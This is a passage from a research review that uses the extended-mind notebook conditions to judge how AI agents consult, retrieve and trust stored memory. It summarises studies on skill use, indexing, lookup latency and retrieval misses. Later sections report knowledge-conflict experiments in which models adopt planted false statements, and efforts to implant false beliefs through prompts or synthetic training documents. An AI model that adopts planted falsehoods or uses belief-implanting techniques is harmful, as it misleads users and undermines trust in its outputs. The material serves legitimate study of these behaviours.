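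Consultation rates ranged from 99.2% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in Codex to 46.4% for Google's small Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite in OpenHands, an open-source harness. With the same weights, Gemini 3.1 Pro opened a relevant skill in 90.4% of runs in Google's own harness but in only 54.0% of runs in OpenHands. A consultation rate therefore describes a model in a particular harness rather than the model alone, which is another reason to treat the two together as the default system.

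In the same results, Gemini 3.1 Pro in OpenHands passed 52.8% of its runs overall and 68.7% of those in which it opened a skill. That leaves a pass rate of about 34% for the runs in which it didn't open one. With no skills supplied, it passed 33.8%. The comparison is rough, because the agent may have skipped skills more often on certain tasks, but unopened skills seem to have given no benefit.

Agents open skills less often with some other models and settings. *Demystifying Agent Skills for Smart Contract Auditing* (2026) tested agents that look for security flaws in blockchain programs. With the same harness and the same 83 skills available, GPT-5.5 opened skills in all 40 audits and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in none. Yet DeepSeek's model had opened skills in 69.3% of its *SkillsBench* runs, which used a different harness. Li and colleagues concluded that finding skills is usually not the bottleneck,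 whereas the auditing study concluded that it is a primary one. Both could be right, since the right skill is harder to notice among 83 general ones than in a folder that an expert assembled for the task.

Developers can get agents to consult a store more often. In *AGENTS.md outperforms skills in our agent evals*, the web company Vercel tested coding agents on features of its Next.js software that were too new to be in the models' training data. When the documentation was available as a skill, the agents never opened it in 56% of cases, and they passed 53% of the tests, the same share as with no documentation. Explicitly instructing them to use the skill raised use to over 95% and the pass rate to 79%, although small changes in the wording of the instruction changed the agents' behavior considerably. Vercel then put an index of the documentation into a file that the harness always loads,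 with an instruction to prefer the documents to training, and the pass rate rose to 100%.

Vercel's explanation for the last result, that the agent no longer had to decide whether to consult the documentation, is only partly right. The always-loaded file held only the index, so the agent still had to open the documents, but it no longer had to realize that documentation might exist and be worth a look. Otto likewise never has to discover that he owns a notebook. Vercel ran its tests in January 2026, and newer models may well look more often unprompted. Lee and colleagues designed their experiment, with 20,400 planned trials on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, to measure how much that rate depends on factors such as a skill's description, the number of rival skills, and a line in the prompt discouraging their use.

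The evidence is thinner for stores of remembered facts. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) logged agents that kept notes while playing games, and separated entries the software injected from entries the agent deliberately looked up. The agents checked memory a median of 1.63 times per decision in the games they won, against 1.21 in the rest, and every winning game averaged at least one deliberate lookup per decision. The agents may have won because they checked memory more, or the games that suited them may have given them more notes worth checking. Reads per decision also don't measure how reliably an agent consults the relevant entry, since it could read its notes twice before one move and still miss that entry.

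Models also search when they don't need to. According to *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026), models ran 0.620 searches per question on average where 0.364 would have been enough, an excess of 70.5%. That estimate assumes a model should ideally stop as soon as it has the right answer. Accuracy peaked at about seven searches and then fell. Unneeded searches cost money, but they hardly count against constancy, since Otto might also check an address he half remembers.

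The remedy of training models to search only when they are unsure could matter more. As a model's weights improved, it would consult the store less often, for reasons any engineer would approve of, and the store would come to hold only information that the weights can't hold.

### Indexed stores and the Library Theorem

A log can record that an agent opened a store without showing that the agent relied on what it found there. The experiments in Zachary Mainen's *The Library Theorem* include a way to check whether it did. They also measure how much an index saves, which is the subject of the theorem.

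Mainen treats the context window as a page, a block of text of limited size, and the store as *N* such pages. The agent can read one page at a time. If nothing tells it what any page contains, it may have to read all *N* in the worst case, and on average it reads (*N* + 1)/2 before finding the one it wants. Now add an index arranged as a tree, in which each index page points to *b* others. Every step down the tree divides the remaining possibilities by *b*, so the agent needs at most

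⌈log_*b* *N*⌉ + 1

reads, where the brackets mean rounding up and the last read is the page itself. With a million pages and a hundred entries on each index page, that is four reads, compared with an average of about half a million. The gap widens for an agent that also writes. If it adds a page of notes at each of *T* steps and looks something up each time, the total cost of scanning grows with *T*², and the total cost with an index grows only a little faster than *T*.

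The mathematics is standard for databases, but it guarantees only that an agent could search this efficiently. Mainen tested whether a real model does, using GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The agent had to find the value for a given key in a store with ten items per page. In the first version, the keys were random numbers and the values random letters, generated anew for each trial, so the answers couldn't already be in the model's weights.

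With 500 items in random order, the agent read a median of 21 pages, close to the 25 that the theory predicts. With a table of contents listing the range of keys on each page, it read one page, not counting the table itself. Accuracy was 94% in both cases, but the agent processed a median of 1,832 tokens per trial with the table and 25,005 without it.

The control is the most useful part for judging whether the agent consulted the table of contents. Mainen shuffled the table so that each page number carried another page's range of keys. If the agent had been ignoring the table, its accuracy would not have changed. But accuracy at 500 items fell from 94% to 58%, because the agent followed the false entries to the wrong pages and fell back on scanning. This is an experimental version of the Twin Otto case, changing the notebook and holding the rest of the system fixed to see whether the behavior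 changes. Developers could run the same test on an agent's notes or a user's stored facts, and the result would be better evidence of consultation than logged reads.

### The encyclopedia test

Mainen repeated the task with material the model knew from training. The keys were English words such as "abattoir" and "acetylene", and the values were one-sentence encyclopedia facts about them. This version also used a two-level index, with a master table listing sections of ten pages and a separate table for each section. The agent got 90% right with 50 or 100 items, 27% with 200, and 43% with 500. In more than half of the 200-item trials, it never opened a page of facts.

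Mainen's explanation is that two routes to an answer compete. When the content is unfamiliar, the model has to follow the lookup procedure. When the content is familiar, it can produce something plausible from its weights, which draws it away from the procedure. If that is correct, the constancy condition is harder to meet, because the store would go unread on subjects that seem familiar to the model, whereas Otto checks his notebook even when a street name sounds familiar.

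But the collapse required both familiar content and a two-level index. With a one-level table of contents, the same agent scored 100% on the same encyclopedia facts at 50, 100 and 200 items and 90% at 500. With a two-level index and random content, accuracy at 200 items was 95%.

The drop in accuracy may also have come from how the store was organized. With ten items to a page and ten pages to a section, a store of 100 items has only one section. At 200 items, where accuracy collapsed, the agent had to choose between sections for the first time. In the encyclopedia version it had to choose by comparing words alphabetically, whereas the keys in the other versions were numbers. The encyclopedia content therefore differed from the rest in both its familiarity and its type of key. A store of invented words with random definitions would separate these two factors, but Mainen didn't include one.

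The agent seems to have failed by running out of tokens, not by giving a wrong answer from memory. At 200 items, 22 of the 30 trials hit a limit of 100,000 tokens, and 27%, or eight trials, succeeded. At 500 items, 17 trials hit the limit and 13 succeeded. Mainen describes the failed trials as loops in which the model kept generating plausible text and tool calls. An agent that trusted its training would have submitted a remembered fact and stopped early.

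The result also comes from a single model. Mainen repeated part of the work with the much stronger GPT-5.4, but only on random content, where it scored 100% in every condition he reports. When the pages were in order but had no index, GPT-5.4 found its target among 500 items in five reads by repeatedly halving the range, while GPT-4o-mini lost track and needed 21. A model that can do that might have no trouble choosing between two alphabetical sections. The encyclopedia result is a reason to test current agents on familiar material, but it is weak evidence of how they would do.

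Mainen also thinks that a store extends a system's cognition only if the system treats it as authoritative. He recommends having language models build indexes, which takes understanding, and having ordinary software follow them. The store would then be consulted almost as often as with always-on retrieval, but the agency problem would return, because the harness would do the looking up.

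## Checking that stored information is quick and easy to reach

An agent can open its store and still fail to retrieve the entry it needs. Clark's restated list requires information to be easily accessible "as and when required", but he does not specify how quick a lookup must be or how often it must succeed.

For a person with a notebook, "easily" covers the time a lookup takes, the effort involved and the chance of finding the right entry. These usually go together, because someone who has to hunt for an entry is slow and more likely to give up. In a machine they can vary separately. A database can return the wrong five notes in under a millisecond, while a slower search that uses a language model to check the candidates may return the right ones. For an agent, effort means extra tool calls and text to process, which an index like the one in *The Library Theorem* can cut sharply.

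### A time budget for lookups

Khan and Lipizzi (2026), in *Memory in the Loop*, treat the access condition as a time budget. They argue that a store can become extended working memory, an external part of the system that holds what it is using for its current task, if an agent can read it quickly enough to do so at every step of its reasoning, while a slower store remains a tool that the agent consults.

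Suppose a reasoning step takes *r* seconds without any lookups, each lookup takes *c* seconds, and the designer will let memory take up a share *b* of the total time. If the agent makes *f* lookups, they take *f* × *c* seconds out of a total of *r* + *f* × *c*. Setting that share equal to *b* and solving for *f* gives the number of lookups the agent can afford per step:

*f* = (*b* / (1 − *b*)) × (*r* / *c*)

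Khan and Lipizzi use a one-second step and a 10% share, which leaves about 111 milliseconds for memory. The table applies the formula to their timings for the two parts of a lookup, embedding the query and searching the store.

| Where the embedding and the search happen | Time per lookup | Lookups per step |
|---|---|---|
| Both on the agent's own machine | 0.117 ms | about 953 |
| Embedding local, store in the cloud | about 110 ms | about 1 |
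| Embedding by an outside service, store local | about 200 ms | about 0.55 |
| Embedding by an outside service, store in the cloud | about 310 ms | about 0.36 |

An agent with the last setup can make about one lookup every three steps. The third row is surprising because a local store doesn't help much if the agent has to send each query elsewhere for its embedding. Khan and Lipizzi make this point and recommend running a small embedding program on the same machine.

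The allowance also grows with *r*. An agent that thinks for 30 seconds between actions could make about 11 lookups with the slowest setup and stay within the same 10%. A store could therefore qualify as working memory because its model became slower. This is odd but not absurd, since Otto's ten seconds of leafing through his notebook are acceptable only because the walk to the museum takes much longer.

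None of these lookups is especially slow by human standards. According to *Cue integration during sentence comprehension*, people take about 250 milliseconds longer to recognize an item outside their focus of attention than one within it, which is in the same range as the slowest setup in the table. That delay evidently doesn't stop human recall from counting as cognitive, so by the parity principle it shouldn't disqualify a store either. The 111-millisecond budget is based on what a designer might tolerate in a fast agent, so using it as a limit on what counts as part of a mind needs further argument.

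### Repeated work when lookups are slow

Khan and Lipizzi also tested whether changing only the speed of a store changes what an agent does. Two small OpenAI models, GPT-5 nano and GPT-5 mini, sorted through 24 security alerts in four batches of six. Half of the alerts were reworded repeats of earlier ones, and the model could see only its last four exchanges, so it lost sight of its earlier work. For each alert, the model chose to investigate or to skip it as a duplicate. Before each investigation, ordinary code searched the store for the same incident and blocked the investigation if it found a match.

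The code had 100 milliseconds per batch for these checks. When too little time remained for another lookup, investigations went ahead unchecked. Khan and Lipizzi then added a delay to each lookup and averaged the results over five sets of alerts for each model. Neither model repeated any work with no delay or a delay of 5 milliseconds. The agents repeated about four of the 12 duplicate investigations with a delay of 30 milliseconds, and 6.2 with 50 milliseconds. With 110 milliseconds, a typical round trip to a cloud database, no lookup fit within the time limit and the agents repeated 7.2 of the 12. The models caught the other five or so on their own.

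The delay never changed what the store returned. All the damage came from checks that the code skipped because of the time limit. With no limit, the code made about 19 lookups per run, which at 110 milliseconds each would have added roughly two seconds to the whole job. The experiment therefore shows that a slow store goes unread when someone limits reading time. That is a good reason to want a fast store, but only because skipped lookups violate the constancy condition. If the designer had been willing to wait, the system would have consulted the slow store every time.

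A simpler arrangement did almost as well. Software retrieved the store's contents once at the start of each batch and left them in the context window, with no further checks until the next batch. The agents repeated 0.6 and 0.4 investigations on average, which was statistically indistinguishable from the fastest store. This arrangement misses duplicates that arise within a batch, because the copy in the window is out of date by then. Khan and Lipizzi's rule of thumb is that the gap between reads is too long if a mistake can arise within it. For example, one read per trip is enough for an address that changes once in a decade.

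Khan developed vxdb, the local database in these tests, as the paper's acknowledgments disclose. His stake in it is less of a concern here because the slow and fast conditions used the same database with different delays added, and any local store of similar speed should give the same result. When Khan and Lipizzi ran a rival database, Qdrant, on the same machine, a lookup took 352 microseconds, against 85 for vxdb. Either is fast enough for an agent to make hundreds of lookups per step. One weakness of the tests is that they simulated the cloud by adding delays and never ran an agent against a real cloud database.

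### Five facts about a trip

In another test, four OpenAI models, ranging from GPT-5 nano to GPT-5.5, each held a trip-planning conversation with a user. The user stated five lasting constraints early on, such as being vegetarian, and at the end asked the model to list them all. The software showed the model only the last four messages, so the constraints were out of view. Without memory, no model recalled any of the five in any run, even when the prompt warned that earlier messages would disappear. Khan and Lipizzi designed the test to produce this failure, and a model that could see the whole conversation would have had no trouble.

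When the models had tools for saving and recalling facts, they recalled between 3.6 and 4.8 of the five constraints on average. The store kept all 244 entries that the agents wrote. But an agent couldn't see what it had already saved, so it saved the same constraint again in different words, up to four times. At the end it searched once, and the recall tool returned only eight entries, of which two to five were copies in every run. Agents missed constraints only in runs where the store had 11 or more entries.

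Khan and Lipizzi confirmed this diagnosis by having the software silently discard any new entry that closely resembled an existing one, without changing the reading procedure. In 18 of 20 fresh runs, the agents then recalled all five constraints. Lookups in the unfiltered store had taken a fraction of a millisecond, well within the time budget, but had still failed to return what the agents had written there. A short lookup time is therefore weak evidence that stored information is easy to reach.

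The agents didn't need a store for this task. When Khan and Lipizzi instead told the models to end every reply with a line restating all the constraints so far, they scored five out of five in all 20 runs. This is like repeating a phone number under one's breath, and it keeps the facts in the context window without any outside memory. Restating adds cost because the model has to write out every fact again in each reply. Over 25 turns, it cost 1.23 to 1.58 times as much as having no memory, while the filtered store cost 1.00 to 1.26 times as much. Khan and Lipizzi expect restating to fail when there are many more facts to carry, but they did not test this.

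### Lucy and the difference between two kinds of memory

The time budget is stricter than any condition in the 1998 paper. Clark and Chalmers granted that Inga probably has a better link to her memory than Otto has to his notebook, but argued that Lucy, whose brain has a poor link to its own memory, still believes the museum is on 53rd Street.

Clark and Chalmers would be more reluctant to say that Lucy believed the address if she had to "struggle hard" to retrieve it, with mixed results, or needed a psychotherapist's help. The problems in these cases are frequent failure and the need for help, rather than a particular retrieval time. A slow store that reliably returns the right entry has neither problem.

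Khan and Lipizzi's argument concerns working memory, which holds what a thinker is using right now, such as the digit to carry in a sum. Otto's address is a standing belief that he needs once per trip, but working memory is of little use if each check takes longer than the step it serves. In their 1998 paper, Clark and Chalmers also mention people who use their fingers as working memory in a tricky calculation, and imagine a future module that plugs into the brain to add short-term memory. They say that while the module is plugged in, the processes involving it are as cognitive as if it had always been there.

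So slow access may rule out a store as extended working memory but not as extended long-term memory. Khan and Lipizzi place Otto's notebook in long-term memory, so it never had to meet their budget. An agent might take two seconds to search a file containing the museum's address. That would make the file a poor place to check for repeated work before every action, but the agent could still rely on it for the address whenever someone asked for a taxi.

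Some philosophers think that a person can have a belief even if it is hard to access. Wadham's *Common-Sense Functionalism and the Extended Mind* discusses a 2009 argument by Mark Sprevak, who imagined a Martian whose beliefs are difficult to access. Sprevak thought that the Martian would still have them, and he built similar cases against Clark's other conditions. He intended this as a problem for Clark, because if no condition is necessary, then none of them can exclude absurd cases, such as a person who believes everything in a book they have never opened.

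Wadham answers that features can matter together even when none of them matters alone. A pen that has run out of ink is still a pen, and so is one that doesn't look like a pen, but a drumstick, which has no ink and doesn't look like a pen, isn't one. Similarly, a store that is hard to search might hold beliefs if the system consults it constantly and trusts what it finds, but it has a much weaker claim if the system also seldom opens it and doubts its contents. This fits the graded reading of the conditions, but Wadham also applies the reasoning to Otto, whose many small differences from Inga might add up to a large one even if Clark can explain away each of them separately. Anyone who uses the conditions as a sliding scale for databases has to accept that how well Otto meets them is open to dispute.

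### Entries that the store holds and the search misses

Lucy's "mixed results" are a more serious problem for AI memory than her slowness. Umanath, Coane and colleagues (2023), in *Ecological validity of don't remember and don't know*, separate two ways in which people fail to recall something. In an availability failure, the information isn't in memory. In an accessibility failure it is there, but the person can't get at it. ("Availability" has another meaning in the notebook conditions, where it concerns whether Otto has the notebook with him.)

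*MemFail* (2026), a set of tests for AI memory systems, includes a clear accessibility failure. A system learned that a woman named Amara writes a postcard to her childhood teacher only when she is in her hometown. A user then asked whether she would write one from a coastal resort far from where she grew up. The store held enough information to answer no, but the search returned only a note that Amara writes such postcards "during certain visits to places" and another about her postcard collection. The model answered "Maybe". Otto would have had the same trouble if his notebook had the museum's address on one page but always fell open at another that said "museum is in Manhattan".

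In *MemAudit*, Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured how common such misses are by comparing what a store holds with what its own search returns. They created 50 simulated users, each with 31 hidden facts about their skills, knowledge, past, character and preferences. Assistants with different memory systems helped these users with ordinary tasks in which the facts could come up, though no task asked for them outright. A language model then tried to reconstruct the 1,550 facts, once from the entire store and once from only the five entries that the system's search returned for each fact.

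| Memory system | Facts recovered from the entire store | Facts recovered from five search results | Net loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-Mem, in which a model writes and links notes | 950 | 769 | 19% |
| Verbatim transcripts | 982 | 682 | 31% |
| Mem0, which extracts short facts | 961 | 628 | 35% |

Each system missed more than a third of the facts even when the reader saw the whole store. Most of these misses were availability failures, or cases in which the store held only a trace of the fact. The last column gives the accessibility failures. Mem0's own search failed to return about one in three of the facts that a reader could find in its store.

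Users would be unlikely to notice what the store had lost, because assistants completed 99.9% of the tasks with or without memory. Giving the model the entire store each time would remove the need to search, but only while the store is small. One system wrote an average of 471 entries of about 1,000 characters each, which was more than the reading model could take in, and the number of facts recovered from its entire store dropped to 197.

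These figures probably overstate the problem for an agent that can search again. Ma and colleagues sent one fixed query for each fact, whereas an agent that suspects it has missed something can rephrase. People do this too. *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians' medical expertise* describes the tip-of-the-tongue state, in which someone senses that they know a word but can't produce it until later. One failed retrieval is therefore poor evidence that the information is gone, since the right cue often brings it back. Inga still believes the address when it escapes her for a minute. But the tip-of-the-tongue state includes a feeling that the word is there, which prompts another attempt. In the Amara case, the model had a vague note that looked like an answer, and nothing in the search results indicated that a better one existed.

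How easily a system reaches an entry also depends on the kind of entry. On a scale from 0 to 1, Mem0's average score for users' preferences about how the assistant should help fell only from 0.77 to 0.74 when the reader had to rely on search. For events in the user's past, it fell from 0.42 to 0.24. Ma and colleagues suggest that past events are harder because recovering them means linking an event to its consequences, which a store may record in separate places or not at all. Clark and Chalmers require Otto's information to be easily available "in most relevant situations". Mem0 plausibly meets that standard for stored preferences but not for past events.

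The search method matters as well. Yuan, Su and Yao (2026), in *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory*, combined three ways of storing long conversations with three ways of searching them, and had GPT-5 mini answer 1,540 questions with each combination. Retrieval failed on 11% to 46% of the questions, depending on the combination. On only 4% to 8%, the model retrieved something relevant and still answered wrongly. The retrieval failures include cases where the system had stored a fact in too little detail, so they mix storage failures with search failures.

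One of the three storage methods avoids most of that ambiguity. It kept the conversation verbatim in short chunks, so almost nothing was lost at the writing stage. Retrieval from this store failed on 35.3% of questions when the software matched keywords, 15.8% when it compared embeddings, and 11.4% when it pooled both sets of results and had GPT-5.2 choose the best five. The stored text was identical each time. If "mixed results" would make us doubt Lucy's belief, the same file could hold a system's beliefs with one search method and fail to with another. This is a further reason to treat the search software as part of the system under test.

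The most reliable of these searches adds a language model call to every query, which almost certainly takes longer than the 110-millisecond round trip that used up Khan and Lipizzi's entire time budget. A designer following their formula would reject it for frequent use. But a designer who wanted the system to have something like Lucy's standing beliefs should choose it, because Lucy can be slow to recall the address and still believe it, as long as she usually does recall it.

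## Checking whether retrieved documents are accepted without scrutiny

An agent may find the right entry and still not rely on it. Clark counts an entry as endorsed if Otto trusts it about as much as a clear memory. A language model's closest equivalent to a clear memory is what training stored in its weights, so applying this standard means measuring how much the model relies on retrieved text compared with its weights.

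Researchers test whether a model accepts retrieved text without scrutiny by deliberately making the text conflict with what the model learned in training. As with Digital Andy's database, the test only works on questions where the two differ.

### How a knowledge-conflict experiment works

A knowledge conflict occurs when text in the context window contradicts what the model learned in training. To create one, researchers ask the model a factual question with nothing else in the window and record its answer. They then choose a false answer of the same kind, such as the wrong capital city, and ask again with a sentence stating it placed before the question. The new response may match the text, the trained answer or neither. The model is very unlikely to have learned the false answer in training, so if it gives that answer, it almost certainly took it from the text.

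Mainen's shuffled table of contents worked in a similar way, but here the model also has its own conflicting answer. That makes the test harsher than what Otto usually faces, because he writes down things he would otherwise forget, so his notebook rarely contradicts something he knows. A model that rejects a planted falsehood about a famous film might still immediately accept a note about a taxi firm.

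### Five models and 450 planted sentences

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) asked five models the same 450 questions with and without a contradicting sentence. The questions come from PopQA, a public set of factual questions, and many are about creative works, such as who directed a film. The study sorted them into three groups of 150 by monthly views of the subject's Wikipedia page, as an estimate of how often the fact appeared in the models' training data.

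The planted sentence about an obscure Gus Trikonis film named David Nutter as its director. In the simplest condition, the model saw that sentence and then the question. In another, the conversation already contained the model's own unaided answer, and the user's next message said that a new source disagreed, gave the sentence and repeated the question. For 100 of the questions, Jeripity Venkata also varied the instructions. One version told the model to answer only from the document, and the other told it to use its own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors.

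| Model | Correct unaided | Followed a lone sentence | Followed it after giving its own answer | Followed it when told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.0% | 99.1% | 85.1% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 62.0% | 98.4% | 84.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.2% | 97.6% | 96.0% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 39.6% | 96.0% | 53.4% | 70.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 49.1% | 84.7% | 72.5% | 50.6% |

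The last column excludes responses that matched neither answer. When instructed to use only the document, all five models followed it essentially every time.

Most models followed a lone sentence about as often on famous facts as on little-known ones. Claude followed it on all the little-known facts and on 98.7% of the best-known ones. Llama was the exception, resisting on 28% of the best-known facts. A few of the sentences it resisted were absurd, including one that named an Assyrian king from about 1800 BCE as the father of the American politician Rand Paul.

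How well known a fact was mattered much more once the model had given its own answer. Claude then followed the text on 95.3% of the little-known facts but only 71.7% of the best-known ones. GPT-5.5 fell from 94.6% to 71.0%, while Gemini's rate hardly changed. Jeripity Venkata's discussion of safety gives 94.6% as GPT-5.5's rate for well-known facts, but the paper's results show that this is the rate for little-known ones.

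Jeripity Venkata argues that a model's earlier answer competes with the text only if the model actually gave that answer. In a further condition, a single message told the model what it had said before and then gave the sentence. GPT-5.5 still followed the text 98.2% of the time and Claude 94.2%. The argument is reasonable, but only the longer conversation included a statement that a new source disagreed, and that statement alone may have made the models less likely to follow the text.

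The models may also have followed the planted sentence because they didn't know the answer. The first column of the table shows that they knew between 40% and 62% of the answers unaided, so on many questions the sentence replaced a wrong guess or no answer. Jeripity Venkata checked this for the single-message condition by separating the questions each model had answered correctly from the rest. GPT-5.5 followed the text on 98.2% of the questions it had got right and 98.3% of those it had got wrong, and Claude on 93.2% and 95.4%. Not knowing the answer therefore doesn't explain why these two models deferred to the text. It does explain much of Llama's behavior, since Llama followed the text on 56.6% of the questions it had got right and 83.0% of those it had got wrong.

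### Why earlier studies disagreed

Earlier researchers reported conflicting results on how often models accept false passages. In 2021, Longpre and colleagues took passages that answered a question, replaced the correct name with a wrong one, and found that models ignored the altered passage about 47% of the time. In 2024, Xie and colleagues gave models fluent passages supporting a wrong answer, and the models followed them about 96% of the time.

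Jeripity Venkata attributes the gap to coherence. If someone changes "Paris" to "London" in a passage about the French capital, the rest of the passage still describes Paris, and a model can detect the mismatch. A passage that is about London from the start has no such mismatch.

Jeripity Venkata's experiment used only short, assertive sentences, so it doesn't test this explanation. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) came closer to testing it. They gave 31 openly available models a bare false statement, such as "The capital of Poland is London", and then a coherent passage of about 120 tokens that elaborated a false claim of the same kind. The passage made every model more likely to give the text's answer, by a median of 19 percentage points and a maximum of 57. Coherence helps, but it may not explain the whole gap, because the models of 2024 also differed from those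 of 2021.

Resisting an incoherent passage is a kind of scrutiny, but it tests the text's coherence rather than its truth. Otto would scrutinize his notebook in the same way if an entry had one street name crossed out and another written over it.

Two older studies gave models several passages at once. Xie and colleagues found that when models see passages on both sides of a question, they prefer the one that agrees with their training. In a 2022 study, Chen and colleagues supplied 50 to 100 passages, and models fell back on memorized answers less than 3.6% of the time. A system that retrieves 20 paragraphs that agree with one another will probably accept them. If the paragraphs disagree, it may favor the ones that match its training, and then its weights effectively determine which entries count.

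### What makes a model side with the text

Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, tested whether language models, like people, trust a claim more or less depending on how it is phrased. They phrased each of 3,462 false claims in 19 ways and analyzed the responses of 16 models. For each model, they kept only the facts that it knew unaided, so that it could not accept a false claim simply because it didn't know the fact, which was a problem in Jeripity Venkata's data. They then asked two yes-or-no questions, such as whether London is the capital of France and whether Paris is, and counted the model as following the text only if both answers agreed with the text.

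Averaged over the models, commands ("Remember that London is the capital of France"), formal language and appeals to authority were more persuasive than most phrasings, while "My brother believes" and "might be" were less persuasive. Much of this is sensible, since a brother's opinion is weaker evidence than the *World Factbook*. The differences also mean that models don't meet a strict reading of automatic endorsement, which would require them to accept everything in the context window equally.

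"Suppose London is the capital of France" was also among the more persuasive phrasings, although it gives no reason to believe the claim. This fits badly with the idea that models were judging evidence. Someone who answers "London" after being asked to suppose it is accepting a premise without believing it. If models treat supposing much like asserting, some of their deference in these experiments is probably the same kind of acceptance.

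The wording of the question matters at least as much as the wording of the text. Fouilhé and colleagues gave Qwen3-14B a false statement about a country's capital. When they used a plain question-and-answer format, the model never gave the capital it had memorized. But when they had it complete the sentence "Of course, the capital of Poland is", with the same false statement still in the prompt, it gave the memorized answer 95% of the time.

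They also inserted the word "not" into the planted sentence, so that it denied London was the capital. This made little difference to the smallest Pythia model, which evidently copied the nearest city name regardless of the sentence's meaning, but it made the largest Pythia model 42 percentage points less likely to answer with the text's city. Adding a paragraph of plant-cell biology between the false statement and the question raised one mid-sized Pythia model's rate of following the text from 29% to 93%, though the same paragraph often had the opposite effect in other model families. A model whose answer depends on an irrelevant paragraph hasn't weighed the claim, and it is a stretch to say the model has endorsed it.

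Both groups found that larger models tended to stick more closely to their training, though not in every family. They tested models of up to about 30 billion parameters, and Fouilhé and colleagues gave theirs raw text without the usual chat format. The much more capable models in Jeripity Venkata's study followed a lone sentence almost every time. Jeripity Venkata suggests that Gemini, at least, defers to the user's text by default, because it resists that text when told to.

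The kind of fact also matters. In *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2025), Isabelle Augenstein describes experiments by her research group in which text given to models changed their answers more easily for facts that never change than for facts that change often. This is awkward for anyone who hopes to keep a model up to date with a store, because a store is most useful for facts that change, such as the address of a museum that has moved. Jeripity Venkata measured change by the number of edits to a subject's Wikidata entry and found no such effect, but nearly all the facts in that study were stable.

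In *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that the choice between the text's answer and the trained one lies along a single direction in the residual stream, the running internal state that each layer of the network reads and adds to. Pushing the state along this direction shifted models from one answer to the other. A direction found using simple factual conflicts also made models use the supplied information more in RAG and memory tasks, across four model families. They interpret this direction as a general preference for external knowledge.

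That would make a model's trust in retrieved text partly a general setting and only partly a judgment of the particular page. Otto similarly trusts his notebook as a whole and doesn't assess each entry. But a general setting that favors outside text could equally be a habit of doing what the prompt seems to want.

The details of the mechanism are less settled. Fouilhé and colleagues translated the state at each layer into words and found that the model's preference between the two answers became clear only in the second half of the network. Gaotang Li, Yuzhong Chen and Hanghang Tong reported in 2025 that components that push the model toward the text can push it toward memory instead when the conflict between the two changes slightly.

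### Separating obedience from endorsement

Suppose a user writes "The capital of France is London. What is the capital of France?" and the model answers "London". It may have accepted the claim, or it may have inferred that the user wants an answer based on the first sentence, as in a school reading test. The knowledge-conflict experiments record the same response either way.

Jeripity Venkata's results fit well with the idea that some models follow a document because they are told to, rather than because they endorse it. GPT-5.5 followed the planted sentence every time when told to use only the document and 6.1% of the time when told to use its own knowledge. But part of this drop is weak evidence about endorsement, because the second instruction also warned that the document might contain errors. On Clark's account, Otto would also grow cautious if told that someone had been meddling with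 his notebook.

GPT-5.5 treated the document as separate from its own knowledge, which is more significant. If someone asked Otto to say from his own knowledge where the museum is, Clark and Chalmers would expect him to open his notebook. The behavior of DeepSeek and Llama is harder to explain by obedience, since they often followed the sentence against explicit instructions. Even on the best-known facts, DeepSeek did so 39.4% of the time.

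A better test is to see how the model uses the information without being asked about it. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) ran such tests in *Believe It or Not* with 24 false facts, such as that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. They asked Claude to write 20 persuasive system prompts (instructions that a developer gives a model before the conversation starts) for each fact, and used the most effective. They then gave the model, Llama 3.3 70B, tasks where the fact was relevant but not mentioned, such as writing code for a smart oven, describing safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimating what bakeries spend on equipment maintenance.

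The prompted model consistently used the false fact in these tasks, unless the fact was blatantly false. This takes much more than repeating a sentence, because the model has to connect oven temperature to maintenance costs and use 450°F as a premise. On this test, a fact in the prompt works much like Otto's address, which he uses to plan his walk without being asked to recite it.

The prompted model often gave up the same facts when Slocum and colleagues challenged it. They told it that it had learned something false and should answer from common sense, asked it to find errors in a text that assumed the fact, and had another model argue with it over four turns. They also trained other copies of the model on about 40,000 artificial documents that took the false fact for granted, which put it in the weights. Those copies mostly kept the fact, except when it contradicted basic science. Slocum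 and colleagues conclude that the prompted model never really believed the fact.

This conclusion may be too quick by Clark's standard, which compares the text with the model's own clear memories. Those memories are not very firm under mild pressure either. In Jeripity Venkata's study, a single contradicting sentence made Claude and GPT-5.5 drop the answers they had just given in about 85% of cases. Giving up a retrieved fact when challenged would count against endorsement only if the model defended comparable facts from its weights more strongly. Slocum and colleagues' comparison with trained-in facts suggests that models do defend those facts more strongly against sustained argument, but the two studies used different models and different kinds of challenge.

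Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, looked at a subtler sign, which is whether the model attributes the fact to the prompt. They placed a false statement in a part of the system prompt marked as containing facts, such as that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas. They then asked for help with a related task, such as planning a trip to Canada's capital. When the unmodified model, Qwen3-8B, went along with a false fact in such tasks, it almost always attributed it to the prompt. In a separate measurement with 80 facts, it acted on the fact in 30% of responses, and did so without citing the prompt in only 8%.

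Sutradhar and Roger count any mention of the prompt as a failure, because they want a model that treats the fact as its own knowledge. The notebook conditions are less strict. Otto can say "according to my notebook, it's on 53rd Street" and set off without doubting it. Citing a source shows that the model distinguishes the text from its own knowledge, but not that it has scrutinized the text.

Their internal measurement is better evidence of doubt. They used the Jacobian lens, which translates the network's intermediate states into the words they point toward. While the unmodified model processed text that treated the false fact as true, words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared well above their usual level. The model seems to have registered the falsehood without being asked about it. Slocum and colleagues got mixed results from classifiers that separate true from false statements by the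 model's internal states. Simple classifiers labeled prompted falsehoods as true, but stricter ones could still tell most of those falsehoods from real knowledge.

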